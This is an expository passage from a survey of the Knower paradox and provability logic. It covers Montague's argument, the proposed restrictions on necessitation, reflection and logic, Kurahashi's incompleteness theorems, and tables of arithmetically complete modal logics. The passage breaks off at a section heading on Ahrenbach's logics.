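David Kaplan and Montague discovered the paradox in 1960 while studying the surprise exam, in which a teacher announces an exam on a day that the class will not know in advance. Their version uses a sentence D that means "I know that this sentence is false", so D ↔ B¬D. De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, set out its three premises:

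- B¬D → ¬D, which is reflection for ¬D.
- B(B¬D → ¬D), which means that the reasoner knows this instance of reflection.
- If ¬D is derivable from B¬D → ¬D, and the reasoner knows B¬D → ¬D, then it knows ¬D.

The sentence D is equivalent to B¬D. Suppose the reflection instance B¬D → ¬D holds. If D were true, B¬D would be true as well, and hence ¬D, so D is false. The reasoner knows the reflection instance, and ¬D follows from it, so by closure the reasoner knows ¬D. Then B¬D is true, and so D is true, which is a contradiction.

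The third premise is monotonicity for implications that arithmetic can prove, which De Vos and colleagues point out is not distribution. The paradox needs even less than monotonicity. Because ¬D is provably equivalent to B¬D → ¬D, congruence is enough to get from knowledge of one to knowledge of the other.

Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, uses G instead of D and states closure as a rule for a single premise. If the reasoner knows φ, and ψ follows from φ using only the axioms and rules of Peano arithmetic, then the reasoner knows ψ. Because the rule has only one premise, it avoids a well-known objection to closure, that small risks of error add up when someone combines many beliefs, as in a lottery where each ticket will probably lose but one must win.

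| Version | Self-trust assumed | Closure assumed | Necessitation assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Montague, 1960 | Reflection and believed reflection | Monotonicity, for implications provable in arithmetic | No |
| Montague, 1963 | Reflection | None | Yes |
| Thomason, 1980 | Believed reflection and weak consistency | Distribution and positive introspection | A weak form |
| Jerzak | Reflection and believed reflection | Monotonicity, for implications provable in Peano arithmetic | No |
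| Schuster and Horsten | Believed reflection and weak consistency | Distribution | Yes |

Maitzen (1998) argued that the Knower paradox refutes closure, including the popular principle that people know whatever they know to follow from something else they know. This principle is close to distribution. Cross (2001), in *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure*, answered with a version of the paradox that does not assume closure, and concluded that this version undermines this kind of argument.

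One way to derive the paradox without assuming that knowledge is closed is to build closure into the predicate. Let B\*φ mean "φ follows in arithmetic from something the reasoner knows". Then B\* obeys monotonicity for arithmetical proofs by definition, even if the reasoner rarely draws the conclusions. Now assume B\*φ → φ for every φ, and that the reasoner knows each of these sentences. A sentence that means "this sentence does not follow from anything I know" then produces a contradiction. Someone who blames closure for the original paradox must blame something else for this one, most obviously the assumption that the reasoner knows B\*φ → φ. But if we may reject that assumption, we could have rejected its counterpart in the original paradox, believed reflection, and kept closure.

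Uzquiano replied in 2004 that closure might be at fault after all. According to Jerzak, Uzquiano thought "a little reflection" should convince any sophisticated person that if they know G, then G must be true, so they can know this instance of the reflection principle.

An opponent of closure could deny that the reasoner knows B\*φ → φ without denying that it knows Bφ → φ. The reasoner can know Bφ → φ just by understanding the word "know". To know B\*φ → φ, it must also know that arithmetical proofs lead from truths to truths, and by Löb's theorem arithmetic does not prove this about itself. The B\* version therefore relies on a stronger claim to self-knowledge than the original.

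A reasoner that obeys necessitation would gain nothing even if Maitzen were right, because Montague's 1963 argument uses no closure. The debate matters only for a knower that can prove something without knowing it.

### Restricting necessitation

A reasoner could accept Bφ → φ for every φ but decline to apply necessitation to what follows from it. In *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, Dean (2014) argues that there are reasons to restrict necessitation this way besides avoiding the paradox. Dean analyses necessitation in a logic that can name individual proofs, and finds that the unrestricted rule depends on an intuitively invalid principle about how "there is a proof" interacts with "this is a proof of φ".

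Alexander and Pedersen (2023), in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*, prove that the restriction works for a propositional version of the Knower. They start with a theory S that contains distribution, belief in every logical truth, and the equivalence p ↔ B¬p, where p takes the place of D. S is closed, meaning it contains Bφ whenever it contains φ. They then add Bφ → φ for every φ, but not B(Bφ → φ).

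To see that the result is consistent, read Bφ as "φ follows from S" and let p be false. The equivalence is then true if ¬p does not follow from S. It does not follow, because S is true in a situation where p and every sentence of the form Bφ are true. The other axioms of S are also true on this reading, so everything that follows from S is true, which is what reflection asserts. Alexander and Pedersen show that the proof still works if S contains positive introspection and many other background principles.

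Kripke's possible-worlds models cannot represent this solution, because necessitation holds in all of them. This also explains an apparent counterexample in *A new modal liar* (Parent 2016), which derives a contradiction from reflection without using the rule of necessitation. The derivation assumes that the equivalence between q and "q is not necessary" is necessary, then moves to a second possible world and applies reflection again there. That step is legitimate only if reflection holds at every world reachable from the first, so the proof tacitly assumes B(Bφ → φ).

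A reasoner might have good reason to accept reflection without believing it in the sense of B. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* draws on Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective knowledge of mathematics. A mathematician might become convinced, perhaps on empirical grounds, that everything she can prove is true, but still doubt that this is mathematically provable. If B stands for what she can prove, she accepts Bφ → φ and rejects B(Bφ → φ).

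Under this weakening, B no longer covers everything the reasoner accepts. In Alexander and Pedersen's model, B describes the theory S, but the reasoner that accepts reflection has a larger theory, so it trusts a smaller version of itself. Lines 1 to 5 of Montague's argument show that this is unavoidable. A reasoner with full reflection proves G and also proves that it does not believe G, so either B leaves out something the reasoner has concluded or the reasoner is wrong about itself. This weakening therefore does not provide full trust, which was supposed to cover the reasoner as it is after accepting reflection.

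C. Anthony Anderson's solution makes the arrangement explicit by splitting B into levels B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on. As de Vos and colleagues explain, the reasoner knows at level 1 that B₀φ → φ and at level 2 that B₁φ → φ, but it doesn't know at any level that the same level is reliable. A chess player at level 1 could trust the conclusions of level 0. But if the next minute's thinking will also use level 1, the player needs level 2 to trust it.

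### Restricting reflection

The other obvious option is to keep necessitation and accept Bφ → φ for fewer sentences. Exempting only G is not enough. The fixed-point lemma also provides a sentence H that means "I do not believe the conjunction of this sentence with 0 = 0". Reflection for H ∧ 0 = 0 leads to a contradiction by the same steps, and H has infinitely many variants. A reasoner without congruence cannot treat these variants as one case, because it may believe H without believing H ∧ 0 = 0.

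If the reasoner obeys congruence, it cannot trust all of its beliefs about what it does not believe. G is equivalent to ¬BG, so by congruence BG is equivalent to B¬BG. Reflection for ¬BG is B¬BG → ¬BG, which is therefore equivalent to BG → ¬BG, line 3 of Montague's argument. Smullyan's type 3 reasoner failed because of the same kind of self-trust. It obeyed distribution, but congruence is enough to cause the failure.

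Trust in beliefs about what one does believe is safer. Schuster and Horsten cite Cezary Cieśliński's theorem that BBφ → Bφ is consistent with necessitation, distribution and weak consistency together. But they doubt that this principle is a law of justified belief. Suppose a mathematician finds a long proof with a subtle mistake that neither she nor her colleagues notice. She is justified in believing that her belief in the theorem is justified, but Schuster and Horsten hold that the belief itself is not justified, because the proof is wrong.

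A more drastic solution is to keep reflection for every sentence and remove G from the language. In Brian Skyrms's hierarchy, a sentence can mention provability only for sentences at lower levels, so no sentence can mention its own provability. De Vos and colleagues judge this too broad because it also removes harmless sentences. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, adds that such hierarchies are hard to motivate and prevent useful self-reference. For example, Gorbow defines common knowledge with a formula that refers to itself.

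Gorbow's own system keeps necessitation and distribution, and has a single knowledge predicate that applies to every sentence. It adds a truth predicate T and replaces the reflection principle Bφ → φ with Bφ → Tφ, which it can express as a single statement about all sentences. The system proves φ exactly when it proves Tφ, but it does not prove Tφ → φ for every φ. It can therefore prove that if the reasoner knows G then G is true, but it cannot infer G from BG, so Montague's argument stops at line 2.

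For arithmetical sentences the system proves Tφ ↔ φ, which gives ordinary reflection for all of them. This is a lot of self-trust for a reasoner with both necessitation and distribution. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the system lacks positive introspection. Gorbow shows that adding BG → BBG for the sentence G would make the system inconsistent.

The system has two further drawbacks. First, it cannot contain the axiom "everything this system proves is known", since it would then prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. Each theorem is known, but the reasoner cannot prove that all of them are, so it cannot identify the predicate it trusts with its own proof procedure. Second, the system is ω-inconsistent, by a theorem about such theories of truth that Vann McGee published in 1985. For some property, it proves of each number that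 the number has the property, but it also proves that some number lacks it. It never proves a plain contradiction, but not everything it proves can be true of the ordinary natural numbers.

### Changing the logic

Replacing classical logic with intuitionistic logic does not block Montague's argument, because line 4 infers ¬BG from the fact that BG leads to a contradiction, and intuitionists accept this form of reductio. Jerzak rejects this step. In the logic K3, sentences can have the value 1, 0 or ½, and negation turns a value v into 1 − v. G and its negation both get the value ½. A sentence with the value ½ can lead to a contradiction without its negation having the value 1, so reductio is invalid.

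K3 alone is too weak to state the principles Jerzak wants to keep. If φ has the value ½, the ordinary conditional φ → φ also has the value ½, so it is not a logical truth. Jerzak therefore adds a stronger conditional devised by Hartry Field, and defines "the reasoner knows φ" as "φ is true in every world the reasoner considers possible". With these changes, reflection, believed reflection and single-premise closure hold without restriction, and Jerzak constructs models to show that no contradiction follows.

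The reasoner loses reductio and the usual way of proving conditionals wherever sentences like G might be involved. Its beliefs are also closed only under the weaker logic, not under Peano arithmetic with classical logic. The two agree on purely arithmetical sentences, since those all have the value 1 or 0. The reasoner could thus do ordinary mathematics as before, but it would have to reason more cautiously about its own beliefs, which is where it wanted to use self-trust.

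Jerzak thinks the trade is worth making for knowledge expressed in natural language, but is less sure about mathematics. Arithmetic refers to sentences through code numbers, and someone can fail to realise which sentence a number stands for. It is therefore less obvious that they know every instance of reflection, and there is less reason to change the logic to keep believed reflection. This is little reason for doubt in the case of a machine that computes the code numbers itself.

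Dialetheists, who hold that some contradictions are true, can accept Montague's conclusion. On their view the reasoner both believes G and does not believe it, and they adopt a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence. Santos (2017), in *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability and the Knower Paradox*, finds this approach to the Knower defensible but discusses a serious objection based on a norm that connects what people may accept with what they know. But a reasoner choosing plans can then no longer assume that a proof that a plan is safe rules out a proof that it is unsafe, so it needs further assurance that contradictions arise only for sentences like G.

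## Which closure rules are compatible with proving one's own consistency?

A reasoner that obeys necessitation cannot have full reflection, but it might still prove the much smaller claim that it is consistent, either in the weak form ¬B(0 = 1) or in the pairwise form ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out both for a reasoner with all the usual closure rules. Whether a reasoner with fewer rules can prove either form depends mainly on positive introspection (Bφ → BBφ). Without introspection, a reasoner can keep all the other rules and still prove pairwise consistency. With introspection, it can prove weak consistency only if it gives up congruence or aggregation, and pairwise consistency only if it gives up both.

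### Three refined incompleteness theorems

These limits come from three theorems of Kurahashi, which use fewer closure rules than the usual second incompleteness theorem. All three assume necessitation and positive introspection.

By the first theorem, a consistent reasoner with congruence and introspection cannot prove pairwise consistency. The proof uses G again, the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If the reasoner could prove pairwise consistency, it would prove each of these lines:

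1. G ↔ ¬BG, by the fixed-point lemma.
2. BG → B¬BG, by congruence from line 1.
3. BG → BBG, by positive introspection.
4. ¬(BBG ∧ B¬BG), which is pairwise consistency for the sentence BG.
5. ¬BG, from lines 2, 3 and 4.
6. G, from lines 5 and 1.
7. BG, by necessitation from line 6.

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. If the reasoner believed G, it would believe both that it believes G and that it does not. A reasoner that can rule out such pairs of beliefs can therefore conclude that it does not believe G, which is equivalent to G.

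*A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi 2020) proved an earlier version, which assumed monotonicity and ruled out a proof of the single sentence "for every φ, I do not believe both φ and ¬φ". The new theorem assumes only congruence. It also rules out more, because it excludes even a proof of pairwise consistency, which is easier to prove than the single sentence.

The second theorem assumes aggregation instead of congruence. A consistent reasoner with aggregation and introspection cannot obey the Rosser rule, by which it proves ¬Bφ whenever it refutes φ. G does not help here, because without congruence the reasoner cannot get from BG to B¬BG. Kurahashi instead uses a sentence S for which the reasoner proves S ↔ B¬X, where X is S ∧ BS. In English, S means "I believe that this sentence is not both true and one of my beliefs".

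1. S ↔ B¬X, by the fixed-point lemma.
2. X → B¬X, from line 1, because X implies S.
3. X → (BS ∧ BBS), because X implies BS, and introspection then gives BBS.
4. X → BX, by aggregation from line 3.
5. X → B(¬X ∧ X), by aggregation from lines 2 and 4.
6. ¬B(¬X ∧ X), by the Rosser rule.
7. ¬X, from lines 5 and 6.
8. B¬X, by necessitation from line 7.
9. S, from lines 8 and 1.
10. BS, by necessitation from line 9.
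11. X, from lines 9 and 10.

Lines 7 and 11 contradict each other. The proof also works for weaker kinds of introspection, such as Bφ → BBBφ, if a longer sentence replaces S.

The third theorem is that a consistent reasoner with congruence, aggregation and introspection cannot prove even weak consistency. Given congruence, a proof of weak consistency yields the Rosser rule, so the second theorem applies. There is also a direct argument from G. If the reasoner believed G, it would believe both BG and ¬BG. Aggregation would combine these into belief in BG ∧ ¬BG, and congruence would turn this into belief in 0 = 1. So from ¬B(0 = 1) the reasoner could derive ¬BG, then G, and then a contradiction as before.

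### Why this improves on the usual theorem

The usual theorem assumes distribution, which amounts to monotonicity plus aggregation. Kurahashi's third theorem needs congruence in place of monotonicity, so the reasoner must treat equivalent sentences alike but need not believe the weaker consequences of what it believes.

Kurahashi constructs a provability predicate that has congruence, aggregation and introspection but is not monotone. Without such an example, this would be a small gain. The predicate's definition excludes a chosen sentence ξ that the reasoner can neither prove nor refute, so the reasoner can prove ¬Bξ. If the predicate were monotone, the reasoner could also prove B(0 = 1) → Bξ, because 0 = 1 implies ξ, and then derive ¬B(0 = 1) from ¬Bξ. The predicate cannot be monotone, because by the third theorem the reasoner cannot prove ¬B(0 = 1).

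Löb's theorem also fails for this predicate. The reasoner proves ¬Bξ, so it also proves Bξ → ξ, but it does not prove ξ. This self-trust is vacuous, because the reasoner has proved that it will never believe ξ, but Löb's theorem rules out even vacuous self-trust about a sentence the reasoner does not prove. The theorem therefore does not follow from congruence, aggregation and introspection alone.

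Kurahashi proves a weaker form that does follow from them. If the reasoner proves B(φ ∧ Bχ) → φ for every sentence χ, then it proves φ. The proof uses the sentence λ from Löb's own argument, with λ ↔ (Bλ → φ):

1. (λ ∧ Bλ) ↔ (φ ∧ Bλ), by the choice of λ.
2. Bλ → B(λ ∧ Bλ), by introspection and aggregation.
3. Bλ → B(φ ∧ Bλ), by congruence from lines 1 and 2.
4. Bλ → φ, from line 3 and the assumption, with λ as χ.
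5. λ, from line 4 and the choice of λ.
6. Bλ, by necessitation from line 5.
7. φ, from lines 6 and 4.

Löb's theorem requires the reasoner to trust only its belief in φ. The weaker Löb's theorem requires it to trust that belief even when it is part of a belief in φ ∧ Bχ, where Bχ is a claim about the reasoner's other beliefs. The two requirements are equivalent for a monotone reasoner, because believing φ ∧ Bχ implies believing φ, so the full Löb's theorem holds. They are also equivalent when φ is 0 = 1, because (0 = 1) ∧ Bχ is equivalent to 0 = 1, so the third theorem is a special case of the weaker Löb's theorem.

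A reasoner can sometimes prove one form of its own consistency even if its beliefs obey all the usual rules. In 1931, Gödel expressed consistency as "there is a sentence that I do not believe". According to Kurahashi's 2020 paper, the reasoner can prove this for some belief predicates that satisfy necessitation, distribution and introspection. But it cannot prove ¬Bφ for any particular sentence φ, because monotonicity would then give it ¬B(0 = 1), which Gödel's second theorem rules out. It cannot prove even Gödel's 1931 statement if it can prove, as single statements about all sentences, that its beliefs obey distribution and include every theorem of pure logic.

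### Arithmetical completeness

The three theorems show that some combinations are impossible. To show that another combination is possible, one has to find a provability predicate that satisfies it. Logicians usually go further and look for a predicate that obeys exactly the laws of a given modal logic.

The provability logic of a predicate is the set of modal formulas that T proves under every translation into arithmetic. A modal logic is arithmetically complete if it is the provability logic of some predicate. The classic example is GL, which adds Löb's axiom B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ to necessitation and distribution. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is the provability logic of the ordinary predicate, "there is a proof of this sentence", assuming that T never proves that a search succeeds when it does not.

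The words "no others" matter because the fixed-point lemma can force a predicate to obey additional laws. For example, ordinary provability obeys the laws of the logic K4, which are necessitation, distribution and positive introspection. But any predicate that obeys these laws must also obey Löb's axiom, which K4 does not prove, so K4 is not arithmetically complete. When a logic is complete, some predicate obeys its laws without self-reference forcing it to obey more.

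The logic N is at the bottom of the scale, and its only rule for B is necessitation. Kogure (2024), in *Arithmetical completeness for some extensions of the pure logic of necessitation*, reports Kurahashi's result that N is the provability logic of some predicate and contains exactly the laws that all provability predicates share. Kogure also extends Montague's theorem about full reflection by showing that no provability predicate obeys BBφ → φ for every φ, or the same law with more Bs. For two Bs, the proof uses a sentence that means "I do not believe that I believe this sentence". A reasoner therefore can't avoid the impossibility by trusting only those beliefs that it also believes it has.

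### The possible combinations

The names of the logics list their principles: C for aggregation, E for congruence, M for monotonicity, N for necessitation, P for weak consistency, D for pairwise consistency and 4 for positive introspection. CNP4, for example, has aggregation, necessitation, weak consistency and positive introspection. K stands for necessitation, monotonicity and aggregation together.

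The next table shows the most that a reasoner with necessitation can prove about its own consistency, given the other closure rules in the left column. The table follows Kogure and Kurahashi's survey.

| Other closure rules | Without introspection | With introspection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pairwise consistency (ND) | Pairwise consistency (ND4) |
| Aggregation | Pairwise consistency (CND) | Weak consistency, but not the Rosser rule (CNP4) |
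| Congruence | Pairwise consistency (END) | Weak consistency and the Rosser rule (ENP4) |
| Monotonicity | Pairwise consistency (MND) | Weak consistency and the Rosser rule (MNP4) |
| Congruence and aggregation | Pairwise consistency (ECND) | Neither (ECN4) |
| Monotonicity and aggregation | Pairwise consistency (KD) | Neither (GL) |

The predicate used for the ENP4 entry is also monotone. Nobody has yet found a non-monotone predicate that has congruence and introspection and whose weak consistency is provable.

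A proof of weak consistency establishes much less in CNP4 than in ENP4 or MNP4. CNP4 has aggregation but no congruence, so a reasoner can prove that it does not believe 0 = 1 without being able to prove the same of other contradictions. Andrzej Mostowski described a predicate of this kind in 1966. Ordinary provability with the single sentence 0 = 1 excluded has the same effect. Aggregation still holds because 0 = 1 is not a conjunction, and introspection holds because Bφ is never the sentence 0 = 1. The reasoner can prove ¬B(0 = 1) directly from the definition but cannot prove ¬B(0 = 2), so it hardly trusts itself. In ENP4 and MNP4, by contrast, the reasoner can prove ¬Bφ for every φ that it refutes.

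The second table shows which logics are arithmetically complete. NR and NR4 have the Rosser rule instead of a consistency axiom.

| Other closure rules | Complete | Open | Not complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N, NP, NR, ND, N4, NP4, NR4, ND4 | | |
| Aggregation | CN, CNP, CND, CN4, CNP4 | | CND4 |
| Congruence | EN, ENP, END | EN4, ENP4, END4 | |
| Monotonicity | MN, MNP, MND, MN4, MNP4 | MND4 | |
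| Congruence and aggregation | ECN, ECND | ECN4 | ECND4 |
| Monotonicity and aggregation | K, KD, GL | | K4, KD4 |

Most of these results are recent. Kogure and Kurahashi settled NP, ND, NP4 and ND4. Their survey lists the five complete logics in the aggregation row as open, but *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates* (2026) has since proved them complete.

### Giving up aggregation: MNP4

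An MNP4 reasoner believes the consequences of each individual belief, knows what it believes, and can prove that it does not believe 0 = 1. Kurahashi was the first to construct a predicate with these properties, using Rosser's way of counting proofs. Kogure and Kurahashi then found one whose provability logic is exactly MNP4.

Löb's theorem fails for this reasoner when φ is 0 = 1. The reasoner proves ¬B(0 = 1), so it also proves B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If Löb's theorem applied, the reasoner would then prove 0 = 1, which it does not, because its beliefs are the theorems of a consistent theory. Löb's theorem fails in the same way for every other sentence the reasoner refutes.

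Without aggregation, Löb's eleven-line proof fails at line 5. When φ is 0 = 1, the sentence λ is equivalent to "I do not believe λ", so it is a version of G. The reasoner can still prove that if it believed λ, it would believe Bλ and would also believe ¬Bλ. But line 5 needs aggregation to combine these into a single contradictory belief, which the reasoner could then rule out having.

The reasoner therefore cannot prove that it has no such pair of beliefs, although someone who assumes that it is consistent can. With congruence and introspection, G is provably equivalent to pairwise consistency for the sentence BG, because the reasoner believes G exactly when it believes both BG and ¬BG. If it believes G, it believes both, as the proof of the first theorem showed. Conversely, if it believes both, then it believes ¬BG, and by congruence it believes G.

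The earlier two-world reasoner that believes anything it cannot exclude is a simple model of MNP4. It never believes 0 = 1, but it can believe both p and ¬p. A planner with MNP4 as its logic can be sure that it will never believe "this plan is safe and this plan is not safe", but its logic does not generally assure it that it won't believe the two halves separately.

### Giving up congruence: ND4

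An ND4 reasoner can prove pairwise consistency and keeps introspection. By the first two theorems, it can have neither congruence nor aggregation. It also cannot have monotonicity, since monotonicity implies congruence.

Neighbourhood models cannot represent such a reasoner, because they identify each sentence with the set of worlds where it is true. Melvin Fitting, Wiktor Marek and Mirosław Truszczyński found suitable models when they introduced N in 1992. In their models, unlike Kripke's, the worlds that the reasoner considers possible can differ from one sentence to another, even if the two sentences mean the same thing.

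For example, suppose there are two worlds, a and b, and p is true only at a. At both worlds, the reasoner considers only a when it evaluates p, and it considers both worlds when it evaluates any other sentence. It therefore believes p but does not believe ¬¬p. Pairwise consistency holds because the reasoner considers a for every sentence, and φ and ¬φ cannot both be true at a. Introspection holds because the reasoner has the same beliefs at both worlds, so if it believes φ, Bφ is true at both. Aggregation fails because the reasoner believes p and believes 0 = 0, but does not believe p ∧ (0 = 0).

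This reasoner's beliefs can depend on how a sentence is worded. For example, Maria might believe that Ann is taller than Bob but not that Bob is shorter than Ann, even though she can prove that the two are equivalent. If the reasoner's beliefs are exactly its theorems, this never happens, because anyone who can prove one of two provably equivalent sentences can prove the other. But the reasoner cannot prove in general that it never happens, so it has to treat each wording as a separate case when it reasons about its future beliefs. Even if it has shown that it can rely on its belief in "nobody will be harmed", it may have to start again for "there is no one who will be harmed".

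The reasoner can even prove that the wording would matter for G: it would not believe ¬BG if it believed G. Believing G would lead it to believe BG by introspection, and by pairwise consistency it would then not believe ¬BG. So it proves BG → ¬B¬BG, although it has also proved that G and ¬BG are equivalent.

Pairwise consistency is also less useful without congruence. It rules out believing both φ and ¬φ, but not believing φ together with some other sentence that contradicts it. For example, Maria can be sure that she does not believe both "Ann is taller than Bob" and "it is not the case that Ann is taller than Bob", but she may have no such assurance about "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is at least as tall as Ann".

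Whatever its other closure rules, a consistent reasoner with necessitation and introspection cannot have the stronger guarantee that whenever it can prove two sentences incompatible, it can also prove that it does not believe both. G and BG are incompatible, because G is equivalent to ¬BG. If the reasoner believed G, it would also believe BG by introspection. A proof that it does not believe both would therefore prove ¬BG, and hence G. Necessitation would then give BG, a contradiction. ND4 avoids this problem only because its consistency axiom is limited to a sentence and its literal negation.

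The reasoner can ignore some changes of wording. Kogure and Kurahashi discuss a predicate, published by Toshiyasu Arai in 1990, that obeys all the laws of ND4 and also B¬¬φ ↔ Bφ. Arai did this by first rewriting sentences in a standard form, with negations as far inside as possible. But by the first theorem, no standard form can cover every equivalence that the reasoner can prove.

If B describes a search, there is also some computation for which an ND4 reasoner cannot prove that it would believe the result. Introspection covers one kind of computation, the search for a proof. Extending it to every search would require the reasoner to prove σ → Bσ for every statement σ of the form "this search succeeds". This is incompatible with proving pairwise consistency, even without congruence. Robert Jeroslow, and Georg Kreisel and Gaisi Takeuti, proved versions of this result in the 1970s. Take a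 sentence σ of this form that is equivalent to B¬σ, which exists because B describes a search. If σ is true, the reasoner believes ¬σ by the choice of σ and believes σ by the extended principle. Pairwise consistency rules this out, so the reasoner proves ¬σ. By necessitation it also proves B¬σ, and therefore σ, which is a contradiction.

### Impossible and open cases

MND4, END4 and CND4 each combine introspection and pairwise consistency with a further closure rule, and all three are consistent as modal logics. For example, the three-world reasoner that decides by majority has necessitation, monotonicity, pairwise consistency and introspection, so it is a model of MND4. Inconsistency arises when the reasoner can form sentences such as G and S.

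Aggregation, introspection and pairwise consistency are axioms of CND4, so a predicate that obeys CND4 obeys them for every arithmetical sentence, including S. The proof of the second theorem then produces a contradiction.

The first theorem may not rule out predicates that obey MND4 or END4. It shows that no provability predicate can have congruence for all arithmetical sentences together with introspection and pairwise consistency. But in a modal logic, the congruence rule applies only to equivalences that the logic itself proves, and these hold for every choice of sentences. The equivalence G ↔ ¬BG holds because of how G is constructed, so no modal logic of this kind proves it. A predicate might therefore obey every law of MND4 and violate congruence only for sentences like G. Kogure and Kurahashi asked whether such a predicate exists, and their later survey leaves the question open. Such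 a predicate would help with self-trust, because the reasoner could prove pairwise consistency, and its beliefs would depend on wording only where equivalences come from arithmetic and not from the modal logic.

EN4, ENP4 and ECN4 are open for a different reason. Kogure proved the completeness of the corresponding logics without introspection by coding neighbourhood models into arithmetic. Introspection is a simple condition on which worlds are accessible from which in Kripke models, but it is a more complicated condition in neighbourhood models, which makes the coding difficult. The three logics might also be incomplete, because self-reference might force some unknown law on every predicate with congruence and introspection, just as it forces Löb's axiom on K4. Such a law would have to be a theorem of MN4, because the predicate whose logic is exactly MN4 also obeys congruence and introspection.

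Another open question from Kurahashi is whether a monotone reasoner can prove weak consistency if it also satisfies the extended principle about searches, σ → Bσ. The known MNP4 predicates show that a monotone reasoner that proves weak consistency can know about its own beliefs, but they do not settle whether it can know as much about every other computation.

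## What happens if introspection is given up instead?

A reasoner that gives up positive introspection (Bφ → BBφ) can keep necessitation, monotonicity and aggregation and still prove pairwise consistency. The logic with exactly these principles is KD. The reasoner has to give up introspection entirely, because slightly weaker versions still yield Löb's theorem.

### What a KD reasoner can prove

Kreisel and Takeuti asked whether Rosser's modified provability predicates obey distribution. Later work showed that only some do. The theory proves a weak consistency statement for each of these predicates, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem none can have both distribution and introspection. Arai constructed one with distribution and another with introspection. Kurahashi (2018), in *Rosser provability and normal modal logics*, then constructed one whose provability logic is exactly KD, so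 self-reference adds no further laws.

For a KD reasoner, introspection about the sentence G, "I do not believe this sentence", is equivalent to G. The earlier proof that congruence and introspection rule out pairwise consistency used introspection only for G and derived G from it. Conversely, if G holds, then BG is false, so BG → BBG is true. A consistent reasoner with necessitation never proves G, so a KD reasoner never proves that it is introspective about G.

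Yet the reasoner is introspective. If it proves φ, then by necessitation it proves Bφ, and then BBφ. So whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. But it has no proof that this will also hold for sentences it has not yet settled.

Giving up positive introspection does not allow a reasoner to have negative introspection, ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ. Applied to G, negative introspection gives ¬BG → B¬BG. Since G is equivalent to ¬BG, B¬BG is equivalent to BG by congruence. So ¬BG implies BG, and the reasoner proves BG. It then proves ¬G, and by necessitation B¬G, which together with BG violates pairwise consistency. Kurahashi constructed a predicate that obeys KD together with a limited version of negative introspection, B¬φ → B¬Bφ. Under this version, if Maria believes that it is not raining, she believes that she does not believe that it is raining.

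*Visibility Theory* (2026) argues that KD captures proof's connection with truth better than GL, the logic of ordinary provability. Its test is whether a principle still holds when "true" replaces "provable". Löb's axiom, B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ, fails because "if φ is true, then φ" holds even when φ is false. The principles of KD pass, but so do positive introspection and full reflection, so the test does not explain why a reasoner should stop at KD.

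KD also limits closure in a way that appears only in statements about many sentences at once. Suppose the reasoner has proved that every plan that passes an audit is safe. For each individual plan, it can then prove that if it believes the plan passes, it believes the plan is safe. The general law would be a single statement covering all plans. Kurahashi reports that if B describes a search and monotonicity holds in this general form, introspection follows. A KD reasoner whose B describes a search must therefore, in some cases, be able to prove each instance but not the general statement.

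Kurahashi (2025) derives introspection from even less, assuming only that congruence holds in the general form and that the reasoner can prove, for every property, "if I believe of some number that it has the property, I believe that some number has it". A KD reasoner can prove this for each number separately.

### Longer chains of belief

A reasoner might try to keep a little self-knowledge by weakening the law to Bφ → BBBφ. If it believes φ, it then believes that it believes that it believes φ, but need not believe simply that it believes φ. Löb's proof no longer works as it stands, because it uses Bλ → BBλ. A different self-referential sentence repairs it. Let λ now mean "if I believe that I believe this sentence, then φ". A reasoner with necessitation and distribution that proves Bφ → φ can then argue as follows:

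1. λ ↔ (BBλ → φ), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. Bλ → B(BBλ → φ), by monotonicity from line 1.
3. Bλ → BBBλ, by the weakened law.
4. Bλ → Bφ, by distribution from lines 2 and 3.
5. BBλ → BBφ, by monotonicity from line 4.
6. BBφ → φ, because monotonicity turns Bφ → φ into BBφ → Bφ.
7. BBλ → φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. λ, from lines 7 and 1.
9. BBλ, by using necessitation twice.
10. φ, from lines 9 and 7.

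So the reasoner can still trust a belief only if it has already proved the belief's content. Taking φ to be 0 = 1 shows that it cannot prove its own weak consistency.

Kurahashi proves the same result for every law Bⁿφ → Bⁿ⁺ᵏφ, where Bⁿ stands for n B's in a row and n and k are at least 1. One of these laws is BBφ → BBBφ, which makes the reasoner introspective only about its beliefs about its own beliefs. A reasoner cannot obey even this law if it is to prove its own consistency and keep distribution.

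The weakening does make a difference to what the reasoner can prove about its own modesty. Sacchetti (2001), in *The Fixed Point Property in Modal Logic*, studied a family of logics that replace Löb's axiom with weaker ones. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2026), in *Proof Theory and Interpolation for Sacchetti's Logics*, write the weaker axiom as

B(Bⁿφ → φ) → Bφ.

For n = 1, Sacchetti's axiom is Löb's axiom. A provability predicate with distribution satisfies Sacchetti's axiom exactly when it satisfies the chain law Bφ → Bⁿ⁺¹φ. Kogure and Kurahashi explain that self-reference forces the axiom on any predicate with distribution and this chain law, just as it forces Löb's axiom on K4. Kurahashi found predicates whose provability logics are exactly Sacchetti's, but these predicates are more complex than a search for a proof. His 2025 paper leaves open which logics the other chain laws lead to,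 and whether a proof search can realise them.

For n = 2, a small Kripke model shows that Löb's axiom does not follow from Sacchetti's axiom. At world a the reasoner considers only b possible, at b only c, and at c no world. The sentence p is false at b and c. At b the reasoner does not believe p, so Bp → p is true there. At a the reasoner therefore believes Bp → p but does not believe p, so Löb's axiom fails, while Sacchetti's axiom for n = 2 holds throughout the model. In Smullyan's terms, a reasoner with this logic is modest, because it proves Bφ → φ only if it proves φ, but it cannot in general prove that it is modest.

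The meaning of G changes as well. *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability* (2018) shows how to rewrite self-referential sentences in these logics without self-reference. In GL, G is equivalent to ¬B(0 = 1), "I am consistent". In Sacchetti's logic for n = 2, it is equivalent to ¬B¬B(0 = 1), "I do not believe that I am consistent".

### Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge and belief

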